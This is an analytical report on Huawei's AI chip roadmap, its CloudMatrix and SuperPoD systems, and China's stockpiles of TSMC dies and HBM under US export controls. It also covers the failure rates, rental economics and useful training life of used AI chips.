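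The September paper also reports a 66% cut in power for the chip's AI unit, which still performs 29 trillion operations per second. The unit's clock is 63% slower, and its voltage has dropped from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would cut power by 58%. Shorter wires and other changes cut the remaining power by about a fifth. To do the same work at 37% of the clock speed, the unit needs about 2.7 times as many arithmetic circuits, and the teardown found that its area had grown 2.5-fold. Most of the saving therefore comes from running more silicon at a lower voltage, which designers can also do without stacking. Stacking made this possible in a phone by fitting the extra silicon into a similar footprint.

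The same trade explains why the chip did not overheat. The AI unit's power per unit of footprint fell by 73%. He's paper acknowledges that this is a design choice. If designers use the time saved by shorter wires to raise the clock speed, power can rise instead.

### Folding an AI chip

Huawei plans to leave LogicFolding out of the Ascend 960, 970 and 980 and first use it in the 990, around 2030. Before then, the company will gain experience by using it in several generations of phone chips.

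An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. Epoch AI puts a phone chip's power at perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend's at hundreds, and heat from the inner layer has to pass through other silicon to escape. Yield is also lower. LogicFolding relies mainly on bonding whole wafers together, which pairs dies before anyone can discard the bad ones. With Epoch AI's example defect rate, 70% of phone dies work, so 49% of two-die stacks would. For 400 mm² dies like those in the Ascend 950, the figures are 35% and 12%. Bonding two wafers of these larger dies would produce about 22 working stacks, containing 44 dies, while the same wafers left separate would produce 124 working dies.

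A lower defect rate would shrink this penalty. If 90% of phone dies worked, 74% of the 400 mm² dies and 55% of their stacks would work. Huawei can also build in spare circuits. The paper by He gives a yield of about 100% with such redundancy, but this appears to describe the bonds and vertical connections, not defects in the dies. Huawei put the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones, which may be a sign that few finished packages work, according to the analysis in IT之家.

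China has some advantages in stacking. Its packaging companies are large and experienced, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in storage chips. Export controls don't cover most bonding and alignment machines, but they do cover some of the equipment for making connections through the silicon, which Huawei would need more of to stack three or more layers.

Huawei (2026) expects its best chips to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. STEEL Team and colleagues converted its roadmap to the Bohr metric, a measure of transistor density, and got 215 million transistors per mm² for 2030 and 295 million for 2031. Two layers of N+3 hold at most 227 million per mm², so the team infers that the jump in 2031 requires a third layer, some EUV, or a much denser DUV process. Even then, the chips would match a 1.4 nm process only in transistors per footprint. Their transistors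 would still be 5 to 7 nm class and need more energy than real 1.4 nm ones.

Other companies' chips also look denser when their layers are added together. By this measure, AMD's MI450X, which stacks a 2 nm-class die on a 3 nm-class one, reaches 460 MTr/mm² in 2026. Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, for a total of over 500 MTr/mm². The Ascend 970, also due in 2028, should have about 137 MTr/mm², so Nvidia's lead in density would grow from twofold to nearly fourfold.

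LogicFolding could undo that increase. Two layers of SMIC's projected N+4 would hold about 276 MTr/mm², which would bring the ratio to Feynman back to just under two. But Huawei would reach this density two years after Feynman, and the ratio assumes Nvidia has not replaced Feynman by then. Stacking would probably keep Huawei from falling further behind in density after 2030, but not let it catch up.

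### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-chip rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. The obvious comparison is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the two, and most of the figures below follow from its ratios and the chips' specifications.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
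|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers (quadrillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 |
| Speed on 8-bit floating-point numbers | not supported | about 360 |
| Memory | about 49 TB | about 14 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1,200 TB/s | about 580 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 140 kW |
| Price | $8 million | about $2.9 million for the chips alone |

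Each Ascend chip is about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei's system uses more than five times as many. It is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's system on 16-bit numbers and has 3.6 times the memory. The extra memory helps most with running finished models.

The CloudMatrix's lead over Nvidia's rack in training depends on the number format. Its 910C chips can do 8-bit arithmetic only on integers, which developers use mainly for running models. A developer who can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers gets about 360 quadrillion operations per second from Nvidia's rack, compared with 300 quadrillion from the CloudMatrix using 16-bit numbers.

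The CloudMatrix uses about four times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system, or roughly 2.5 times as much per 16-bit operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the per-operation ratio at 2.3, and slightly different power estimates would explain the gap. SiliconANGLE (2025) attributes the 559 kW figure for the CloudMatrix's power use to Huawei.

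An analyst at Hutong Research, cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, puts the price of the CloudMatrix at $8 million and thinks smaller Chinese developers can't afford it. That is about $27,000 per quadrillion operations per second. Nvidia's chips would cost $16,000 on the same measure if each costs as much as the $40,000 B300, not counting the rest of the rack.

The network accounts for much of the extra cost and power. Copper cables carry fast signals only a short distance, which is enough for Nvidia's single rack, but Huawei's 16 racks need optical fibre. The CloudMatrix has 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia designed an optically linked system of 256 chips in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

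Matching the 16-bit computing performance of 100,000 H100s would take about 330 CloudMatrix systems, with 127,000 Ascend chips and 2.3 million transceivers. The systems would cost $2.6 billion and draw 184 MW. If one transceiver in 200 failed each year, the cluster would lose about 31 a day. Chips in a training run regularly wait for each other's results, so the software has to route around each failure or restart from a saved copy of the model.

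### Why an 8,192-chip SuperPoD has slower links

All 384 chips in a CloudMatrix can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they send it to. Engineers call such a network non-blocking. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow, describes the design. The system has 48 nodes of eight chips each, and every node connects to seven separate networks. Each network has 16 central switches, and every node has one link to each switch. Each switch has 48 ports, one for each node.

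A 49th node would have nowhere to connect. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950s, which would be 1,024 nodes of eight chips. To keep such a network non-blocking, Huawei would need either switches with far more ports or another layer of switches, with enough links to carry all the traffic from the layers below. The number of switches and optical links would grow, and so would the number of failures.

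Huawei instead arranges the SuperPoD in a hierarchy. It links 64 chips within a rack, 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups into the full system. Chips in the same rack have the fastest connections, while chips in different groups share links that can become congested. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but a distant chip may receive that data more slowly.

If the links leaving each group could carry a quarter of what its chips can send, and every chip sent equal amounts to all the others, the shared links would limit each chip to about 0.29 TB/s, because seven-eighths of the chips are in other groups. The real limit could be higher or lower. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of the SuperPoD, which is needed to judge it.

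Training can work well on such a network if most of the traffic stays local. Developers divide the work among chips in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications, so chips must exchange results within every layer. Mixture-of-experts models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Expert parallelism spreads these experts across chips, which also produces heavy traffic. Data parallelism gives each group of chips different examples, and the groups exchange much less data. A developer can therefore put the chips that share a matrix multiplication in one rack and use the slower links for data parallelism.

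Nvidia's links also slow down outside the rack, where each Blackwell chip can send only 0.1 TB/s, compared with 0.9 TB/s within it. Huawei's larger systems let developers spread heavy traffic over more chips before bandwidth drops like this, which weaker chips need more because each one does a smaller share of the work. Nvidia is also expanding its systems. Rubin doubles the speed within a rack to 1.8 TB/s, and a 576-chip version of Rubin Ultra is due in 2028.

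### Running finished models on Ascend chips

The most detailed performance figures for the CloudMatrix are for running a finished model rather than training one. Zuo and colleagues used it to run DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 37 billion of them for each token, or word fragment. Each Ascend chip processed 6,688 tokens of users' requests per second or generated 1,943 tokens of answers per second.

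A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token. By that rule, the chips ran at about a third of their peak 8-bit speed when reading requests and at about a tenth when generating answers. The second figure is lower because the speed of generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

DeepSeek's service generated an average of 1,850 tokens per second on each Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The Ascend result is 5% higher. The two chips have similar memory bandwidth, so similar results are plausible, but Huawei's number comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's from a service with real users. The comparison shows that the CloudMatrix can run large models efficiently. Training is different because it needs more precise arithmetic and has to keep thousands of chips synchronized for weeks.

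### Software and training runs

Programs run on Ascend chips using CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. CANN translates models written in common frameworks such as PyTorch into instructions for the chip. It also combines small operations into larger ones, plans memory use and manages communication between chips. Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing programs to Ascend as almost frictionless.

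Training on Ascend chips has gone worse outside Huawei. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. This second-hand account does not separate software faults from hardware failures. Still, it shows that a developer with unusually strong engineers and direct support from Huawei could not rely on the platform at the time.

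Huawei has had more success with its own models. It says that in 2025 it trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascends at more than 50% utilisation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The same year, Huawei reported 30% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascends for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token. The lower utilisation is consistent with the heavier communication that mixture-of-experts models need.

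These runs show that Ascends can train large models at reasonable utilisation. But the people who ran them could adapt the model to the chip and had close access to the engineers who wrote CANN. The runs were also small by 2026 standards. A 100-day run on 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 16 times as many operations as Pangu Ultra's. More chips mean more communication and more failures, so Huawei's utilisation figures may not hold at that scale.

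Software can greatly affect performance on the same hardware. In one test that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia's GB300 rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Improving CANN could therefore make Ascend chips much faster. Huawei has released many of CANN's components as open source, and the Ascend 950 adds hardware support for the programming style that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to move programs from Nvidia chips. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips also have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults. DeepSeek still plans to install Ascends at its site in Inner Mongolia.

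If a developer gets 30% utilisation from Ascends and would get 40% from Nvidia chips, it needs a third more Ascends than it would at equal utilisation. Better software could close that gap without using more wafers or memory.

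## How far stockpiles of dies, memory and chips stretch

Much of Huawei's recent output contains parts that Chinese companies bought abroad before export controls stopped the sales. They stocked up on finished chips, logic dies, memory and chipmaking machines, each of which relieves a different shortage. A finished chip adds compute as soon as its owner connects it. Logic dies add compute only after a packaging plant joins them to enough memory, and memory likewise needs dies. Machines take the longest to help because a factory has to install them and then process wafers for months, but they can keep producing for years.

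### The dies from TSMC

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US restrictions cut the company off. It kept making chips for other Chinese designers, including Sophgo. Sophgo ordered a design that matched the logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million of these dies and that they probably went to Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number at just over 2.9 million. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a lower figure from government officials of more than two million. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

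The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any AI chips made at 7 nm or below. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei. It also limited advanced chip production to approved designers, which should make it much harder to refill the stockpile through another shell company.

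Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, so the estimate is consistent with the penalty of $1 billion or more that Reuters' sources thought TSMC might face.

The dies were worth far more to Huawei than their price. CSIS estimates that a wafer has room for about 80 Ascend 910B dies and that only 16 of them worked fully when SMIC made them. At that rate, SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers to produce 2.9 million good dies. It was processing 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, so the stockpile saved it nine months of its entire 7 nm output.

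A second teardown showed that Huawei was still using these parts a year later. TechInsights found TSMC dies and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in several Ascend 910C samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had examined in October 2024, not a newer product. This suggests the parts came from an old stockpile rather than a new source of supply. But a few samples can't show what share of all 910Cs contain foreign parts.

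Huawei may hold other TSMC-made parts. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made the main network switches for the CloudMatrix through shell companies, and that Huawei has been stockpiling them. Each switch made abroad leaves more of SMIC's wafers for AI chips.

### The memory and the December 2024 rule

Chinese companies had months of warning before the United States restricted HBM. Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying extra HBM from Samsung since early 2024, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, which was two generations behind the latest version. Samsung was a willing seller because it had failed to win enough HBM orders from Western chip designers.

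The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the part on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also applies to Korean memory, because the United States claims authority over certain foreign products made with US technology, software or tools.

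China had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks in total, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so if 80% of packages work, those 7 million were enough for 700,000 working chips, or about 550,000 H100e. That is more than 60% of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

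### How long a stockpile lasts

A stockpile shrinks only when use exceeds new supply:

months until it runs out = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly new supply)

This gives the time until a part runs out, but the part may stop being useful sooner if the part it is used with runs out first. The Ascend 910B has one logic die and four memory stacks, and the 910C has two dies and eight stacks, so both need four stacks per die. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, which is enough for 2.6 million dies. There were slightly more dies than that from TSMC alone, and SMIC was making more dies.

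In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the memory to run out by the end of that year and the TSMC dies to last until about mid-2026. Epoch AI later estimated that some of the memory would last into 2026. The table uses Epoch AI's assumptions, including that 20% of packages fail and the memory in them is lost.

| Huawei's memory stockpile | Stacks (million) |
|---|---|
| Received before the controls | 10.4 |
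| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025 | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025 | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei used roughly 500,000 stacks a month for the 910C in 2025. At that rate, the remaining stacks would last less than six months without new supply. Epoch AI raises the total for 2026 to 430,000 chips because Huawei probably used smuggled memory in place of some stockpiled stacks in 2025.

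The two forecasts of when the memory would run out are closer than they look. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025. With the same packaging losses, those chips would have used about 9.8 million stacks and left 0.6 million. The forecasts therefore differ mainly in how much of Huawei's 2024 production came out of the stockpile. Either way, most of the memory was gone within about a year of the controls.

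Huawei's stockpiled memory stacks are too small and too slow for its newer chip, the Ascend 950DT. They hold 16 GB each, and the 950DT needs stacks of at least 24 GB. Huawei can use up the old memory only by continuing to make the 910C. The 910C's large dies are expensive to make at SMIC's yields, so leftover TSMC dies are especially valuable for that chip.

### Three weeks of Nvidia's output

At eight stacks per chip, all 13 million stacks would make about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Each 910C counts as about 0.79 H100e, so they would provide 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, or about 63,000 a day. China's whole memory stockpile was equivalent to about 20 days of Nvidia's projected 2026 output, or 16 days if a fifth of the packages fail.

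A fixed stockpile is worth fewer days each year because output keeps growing:

days of output = 365 × stock ÷ (starting annual output × yearly growth factor ^ years passed)

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output will approach 100 million H100e in 2028, which means it roughly doubles every year. The same 1.3 million H100e would then equal about ten days of Nvidia's output in 2027 and five days in 2028. This gives Huawei a reason to use its stockpile quickly, because a part that waits a year before going into a chip contributes only half as large a share of the compute produced in the year it is used.

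The stockpile was large compared with China's own production, though. At Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100e, it would take nearly 18 months to produce 1.3 million H100e. This comparison matters more than the one with Nvidia for a Chinese developer choosing between an Ascend and no chip at all.

### Covering the years of a ramp-up

The strategic reason to stockpile is to gain time to build a domestic supply. If Huawei had used its 10.4 million memory stacks at 500,000 a month from the start of 2025, with no new supply, they would have lasted 21 months, until autumn 2026. If Chinese memory makers had instead raised their output steadily from zero to 500,000 usable stacks a month, the stockpile would have had to cover only half of total use. It would have lasted 42 months, until mid-2028, when domestic output would have met all of Huawei's needs.

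Nearly two years after the controls, Chinese memory makers had still not begun volume production of HBM, and prices suggest that the stockpile is running short. The Ascend 910C rose from 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,000) by September, according to TechCentral.ie's *Prices of Chinese AI chips soar due to shortage of HBM memory*. HBM is scarce worldwide, so higher prices alone would not prove that the stockpile is empty. However, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory for the Ascend 960DT, its next flagship, which makes it unlikely that Huawei has much left.

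The same strategy worked better for logic. Huawei used TSMC's dies through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded, and by 2026 memory was a tighter limit than logic. But the memory shortage limited how many dies Huawei could use, so SMIC didn't need to make as many.

### Stockpiled machines and spare parts

Chinese factories have had several chances to stock up on machines. When the United States announces new controls, it often exempts Japanese and Dutch companies, whose governments may follow about six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese buyers can rush to order years' worth of equipment. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% in a year, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

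SMIC bought lithography machines from ASML before the Dutch controls of 2023. Industry sources told CSIS that by December 2024 SMIC had enough of them to process 85,000 wafers a month across its 14 nm and 7 nm factories. Yet it was producing only 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, because it lacked American machines for etching, depositing films and inspecting wafers. A lithography machine is of little use if the next step has no spare capacity. The shortage of inspection machines also kept SMIC from improving its yield.

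Other Chinese factories had the missing machines. Two companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought them legally by telling their American suppliers that they would only make chips less advanced than 14 nm. They had too few customers to use all the equipment, and some of it had never run. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC's 7 nm plant in Shanghai acquired machines from both companies and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan in a deal that closed in early 2025. SMIC then expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of the year.

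At 16 good dies per wafer, an extra 30,000 wafers a month would yield 480,000 Ascend dies, enough to match the entire TSMC stockpile every six months. But SMIC may have missed its target. A year after the transfer, Nikkei's sources still put all of China below 20,000 wafers a month. If they are right, SMIC was either still installing the machines or held back by a different shortage.

CXMT, the memory maker, shows more clearly that stockpiled machines let a factory start learning a process, but that the learning still takes years. According to Patel and colleagues, it stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the restricted list, though the listing never came. In September 2025 it had still not built the lines needed to turn its ordinary memory wafers into HBM, and a year later its HBM yields were still low.

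Hoarded machines also need spare parts, and a stockpile of parts runs down just as a stockpile of memory does. If imports stop, a three-year supply can last six years, provided domestic suppliers cover half of what the factory uses. Imports have not stopped entirely. Patel and colleagues point out that suppliers in countries without matching controls, such as Switzerland, can still sell important components to China.

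### Finished chips and idle data centres

Chinese companies also bought finished chips while they could. After the first US controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, slightly restricted chips that it could legally sell in China until the US tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia's sales to China over that year exceeded $9 billion, according to CSIS, although some of that was for products with little use in AI. Even if buyers had spent all of it on chips at the H100's price of $34,000, they would have got about 265,000. If each chip were as fast as an H100, their combined computing power would equal four days of Nvidia's 2026 output. The chips still mattered a great deal at the time. DeepSeek, for example, reported using H800s to train its V3 model.

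Some of the chips China already had sat idle in early 2025. CSIS cites an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that attributed the country's compute shortage more to poor deployment than to a lack of chips. Owners had spread the chips across many small and medium-sized data centres, which often had little to run. The Chinese magazine *Caijing* found that Huawei's Ascend chips were the most likely to sit unused, because few AI models worked on them. The government had begun to press owners to hand their spare computing power to cloud providers.

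Putting idle chips to work raises China's usable compute without new production, but it helps training less than the number of chips implies, because chips in scattered data centres lack the fast links that a large training run needs. They are better suited to serving users or running small experiments, which can still free well-connected chips for training. The reserve of idle chips has probably shrunk, because Ascend chips have become scarce and buyers are paying more even for older versions.

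## How long used chips stay useful for training

An AI chip's working life can end when the chip breaks, when it costs more to run than its output is worth, or when developers stop using it for their largest models. These events can happen years apart. Breakage matters most to a country that struggles to replace its chips, because the country can choose to keep running chips that richer owners would retire.

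### How often chips fail

Most public failure data comes from large training runs, where one fault usually forces all the chips to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues describe a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips and estimate the failure rate for 100,000. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures for OPT-175B, an older Meta language model, and for a 3,000-chip cluster. *SIGMA* (2025) covers more than 1,600 newly installed chips. The last two columns of the table put these figures on a common scale, assuming the 32,000-chip job used eight chips per server.

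| Run or cluster | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption | Interruptions per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 14 hours | 14,000 | 0.63 |
| 3,000-chip cluster | 3,000 | 57 hours at best | 170,000 | 0.05 |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 0.10 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger job | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 0.29 |
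| Newly installed chips | over 1,600 | 4.3 hours | 7,000 | 1.26 |

New hardware fails most often, probably because its operators have not yet found the faulty parts and software bugs. Meta reduced its failure rate by removing malfunctioning chips. Its estimate for 100,000 chips implies almost three times as many failures per chip as in the 32,000-chip job, so something besides the number of chips must also get worse with size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimated failure rate for 100,000 chips, at one failure every 30 minutes.

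Most interruptions to a training job do not destroy a chip. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 chips. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, the AI chips, including their memory, caused 32% of the interruptions. The rest came from other server parts, the network, software and maintenance. Chip faults occurred at a rate of about 0.03 per chip per year, so Meta would have lost about 3% of its chips a year even if every such fault had destroyed one.

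Other published rates are higher. An AFP report on SpaceDaily cites an annual failure rate of 9% from a Meta study of its Llama model. This rate probably also counts faults that stopped the run, not chips Meta had to throw away. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. IBM's rate may count whole servers. But if an operator could not get repairs, even 2% a month would remove more than a fifth of its hardware in a year.

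Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s. The H100s had 96 GB of memory and the A100s had 40 GB, so the H100s had about a third more errors per gigabyte.

### When a chip stops paying for itself

Once an owner has bought a chip, the purchase price is gone whatever happens next. The owner gains by keeping the chip running as long as:

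value of its output > electricity + space + upkeep

Cloud rents give a rough measure of that value. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank Institute for Progress, lists median rents for eight-chip servers in late 2025. The table divides these rents by eight to get the rent per chip and assumes electricity costs 7 cents per kWh.

| Chip | Released | Rent per hour | Power with server (kW) | Electricity per hour | Rent per kWh |
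|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | $0.47 | 0.44 | $0.03 | $1.07 |
| A100 | 2020 | $1.38 | 0.81 | $0.06 | $1.69 |
| H200 | 2024 | $2.82 | 1.28 | $0.09 | $2.21 |
| B300 | 2025 | $5.16 | 1.89 | $0.13 | $2.73 |

Even the eight-year-old V100 rented for about 15 times the cost of its electricity. Switching the chip off would make sense only if space and upkeep cost far more than power.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reported that rents had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. If the A100's rent rose by the same percentage, it would be about $1.80 an hour. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor. In mid-2025, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, provided over 70% of the computing power in xAI's Colossus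 fleet.

These prices bear on a dispute over how long companies should assume a chip will last. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life. A $34,000 H100 adds $11,300 a year to reported expenses on a three-year schedule and $5,700 on a six-year one, so a longer schedule raises reported profits. The investor Michael Burry thinks the realistic life is two or three years, according to the AFP report. Gil Luria, of the financial firm D.A. Davidson, said that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there were few circumstances in which Hopper was still fine.

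The claim that chips physically last only three years has a weak basis. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, an essay from June 2026, traces the claim to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed architect at Google.

Luria's figure would make a used H100 worth $3,400 to $5,100, which is hard to reconcile with current rents. An A100 rented out constantly at $1.38 an hour brings in about $12,000 a year, as much as Epoch AI estimates it cost new. Networking, staff, idle hours and the cloud company's margin take a large part of that. But if even a quarter remained, a buyer who paid 15% of the original price would recover the money in about seven months. Resale prices that low make sense only if buyers expect rents to fall steeply, but rents rose in the first months of 2026.

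When electricity is scarce, owners may replace chips that still make money. A B300 earned $1.04 more per kilowatt-hour than an A100, or about $9,100 more a year for each kilowatt in constant use. At $40,000 per chip, enough B300 capacity to use one kilowatt costs about $21,000, so the swap would pay for itself in a little over two years. Owners who are short of power therefore have a reason to retire working A100s, unless, like some Chinese owners, they cannot buy B300s.

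Old chips also lose value faster in some uses than in others. Epoch AI's model estimates that one GB300, a version of the B300, can serve as many simultaneous requests from AI agents as eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In a test with a real AI model, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput, so the true ratio may be smaller. For training with 8-bit numbers, IFP estimates that an H200 delivers 70% as much compute per dollar as a B300. On these figures, a Hopper owner may do better to keep using the chips for training and use Blackwell chips to serve agents, although people often expect old chips to move from training to serving users.

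### Four years at the frontier

Developers stop using a chip for their largest models long before it becomes worthless. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The median was 3.9 years for the five finished designs from the V100 onward, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years, and 2.6 years for seven earlier designs.

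This estimate of training life comes from only five designs, and it is slightly too high because developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. IFP rounded the result to four years and expected Hopper chips to remain relevant for frontier training throughout 2026. It also found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, mainly used Hopper chips.

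That count overstates Hopper's dominance. IFP itself estimates that Hopper chips provided only 35% of the combined computing power of Hopper and Blackwell at the end of 2025. Many Blackwells were presumably in undocumented clusters or not yet installed.

The H100 first shipped in the third quarter of 2022, so it was four years old by autumn 2026. By then it made up a large but shrinking share of the fleet. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked 460,904 installed Hopper chips in June, compared with 41,208 A100s. But Blackwell already provided half the peak computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide.

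Newer chips are also displacing older ones faster. In data from Epoch AI, the V100's generation fell below half of Nvidia's installed computing power a little over four years after its introduction. The A100's generation did so after just under four years, and Hopper, the H200's generation, within about three. Nvidia now releases a new generation every year, so the richest companies may use the H200 for frontier training for less than four years.

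The size of the largest sites explains much of this. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI aimed to expand its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s in 2026. Matching that with Hopper chips would take nearly 40% of the 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s that IFP estimates exist.

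All of these figures show when developers who can buy the next generation of chips replace their old ones. A Chinese developer without a replacement can keep training on a chip for as long as it works.

### What holds old chips back in large runs

A developer with old chips can match a newer cluster's total speed by using more of them, but must then split the model into smaller pieces for the chips to store and exchange. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its latest correction and several running averages. A 2-trillion-parameter model, the size of one that Salpekar and colleagues mention, would need 32 TB. That would fill 800 A100s with 40 GB each, but only about 170 of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack. Intermediate results take up additional memory.

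Hopper servers link eight chips at full speed, while the GB200 rack links 72. Nvidia found that utilisation fell by a factor of 3.5 when it spread a finished model over up to 64 H200s with poor networking between servers. IFP argues most training does not need such large groups of closely linked chips. But a cluster of older chips also fills more racks and buildings. In Meta's network, signals took seven times as long between racks as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings.

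A change in number formats could have a larger effect on how long Hopper chips stay useful, because they cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers as Blackwell chips can. IFP estimates that a Hopper cluster provides 70% as much compute per dollar as a B300 cluster at 8 bits, and that this would drop to 20% if developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers throughout. In late 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained that way, and most models still used 16-bit formats. New formats have taken three to four years to spread. If 4-bit training spreads at the same pace, Hopper would stay competitive on cost until about 2028.

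Mixing chip generations in one training run is wasteful unless the developer gives the faster chips more work. Suppose a cluster has equal numbers of H100s and A100s, and each A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the H100s sit idle two-thirds of the time, and the cluster is only two-thirds as fast as the H100s would be alone. With data parallelism, the developer can avoid this by putting each generation in its own groups and sending more training data to the faster groups.

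Different hardware can produce nearly the same training results. Meta trains tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD chips, and the training loss, which measures prediction error, differs by no more than 0.3% between the two, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). But that figure compares separate runs on each kind of chip, which is easier than combining both kinds in a single run.

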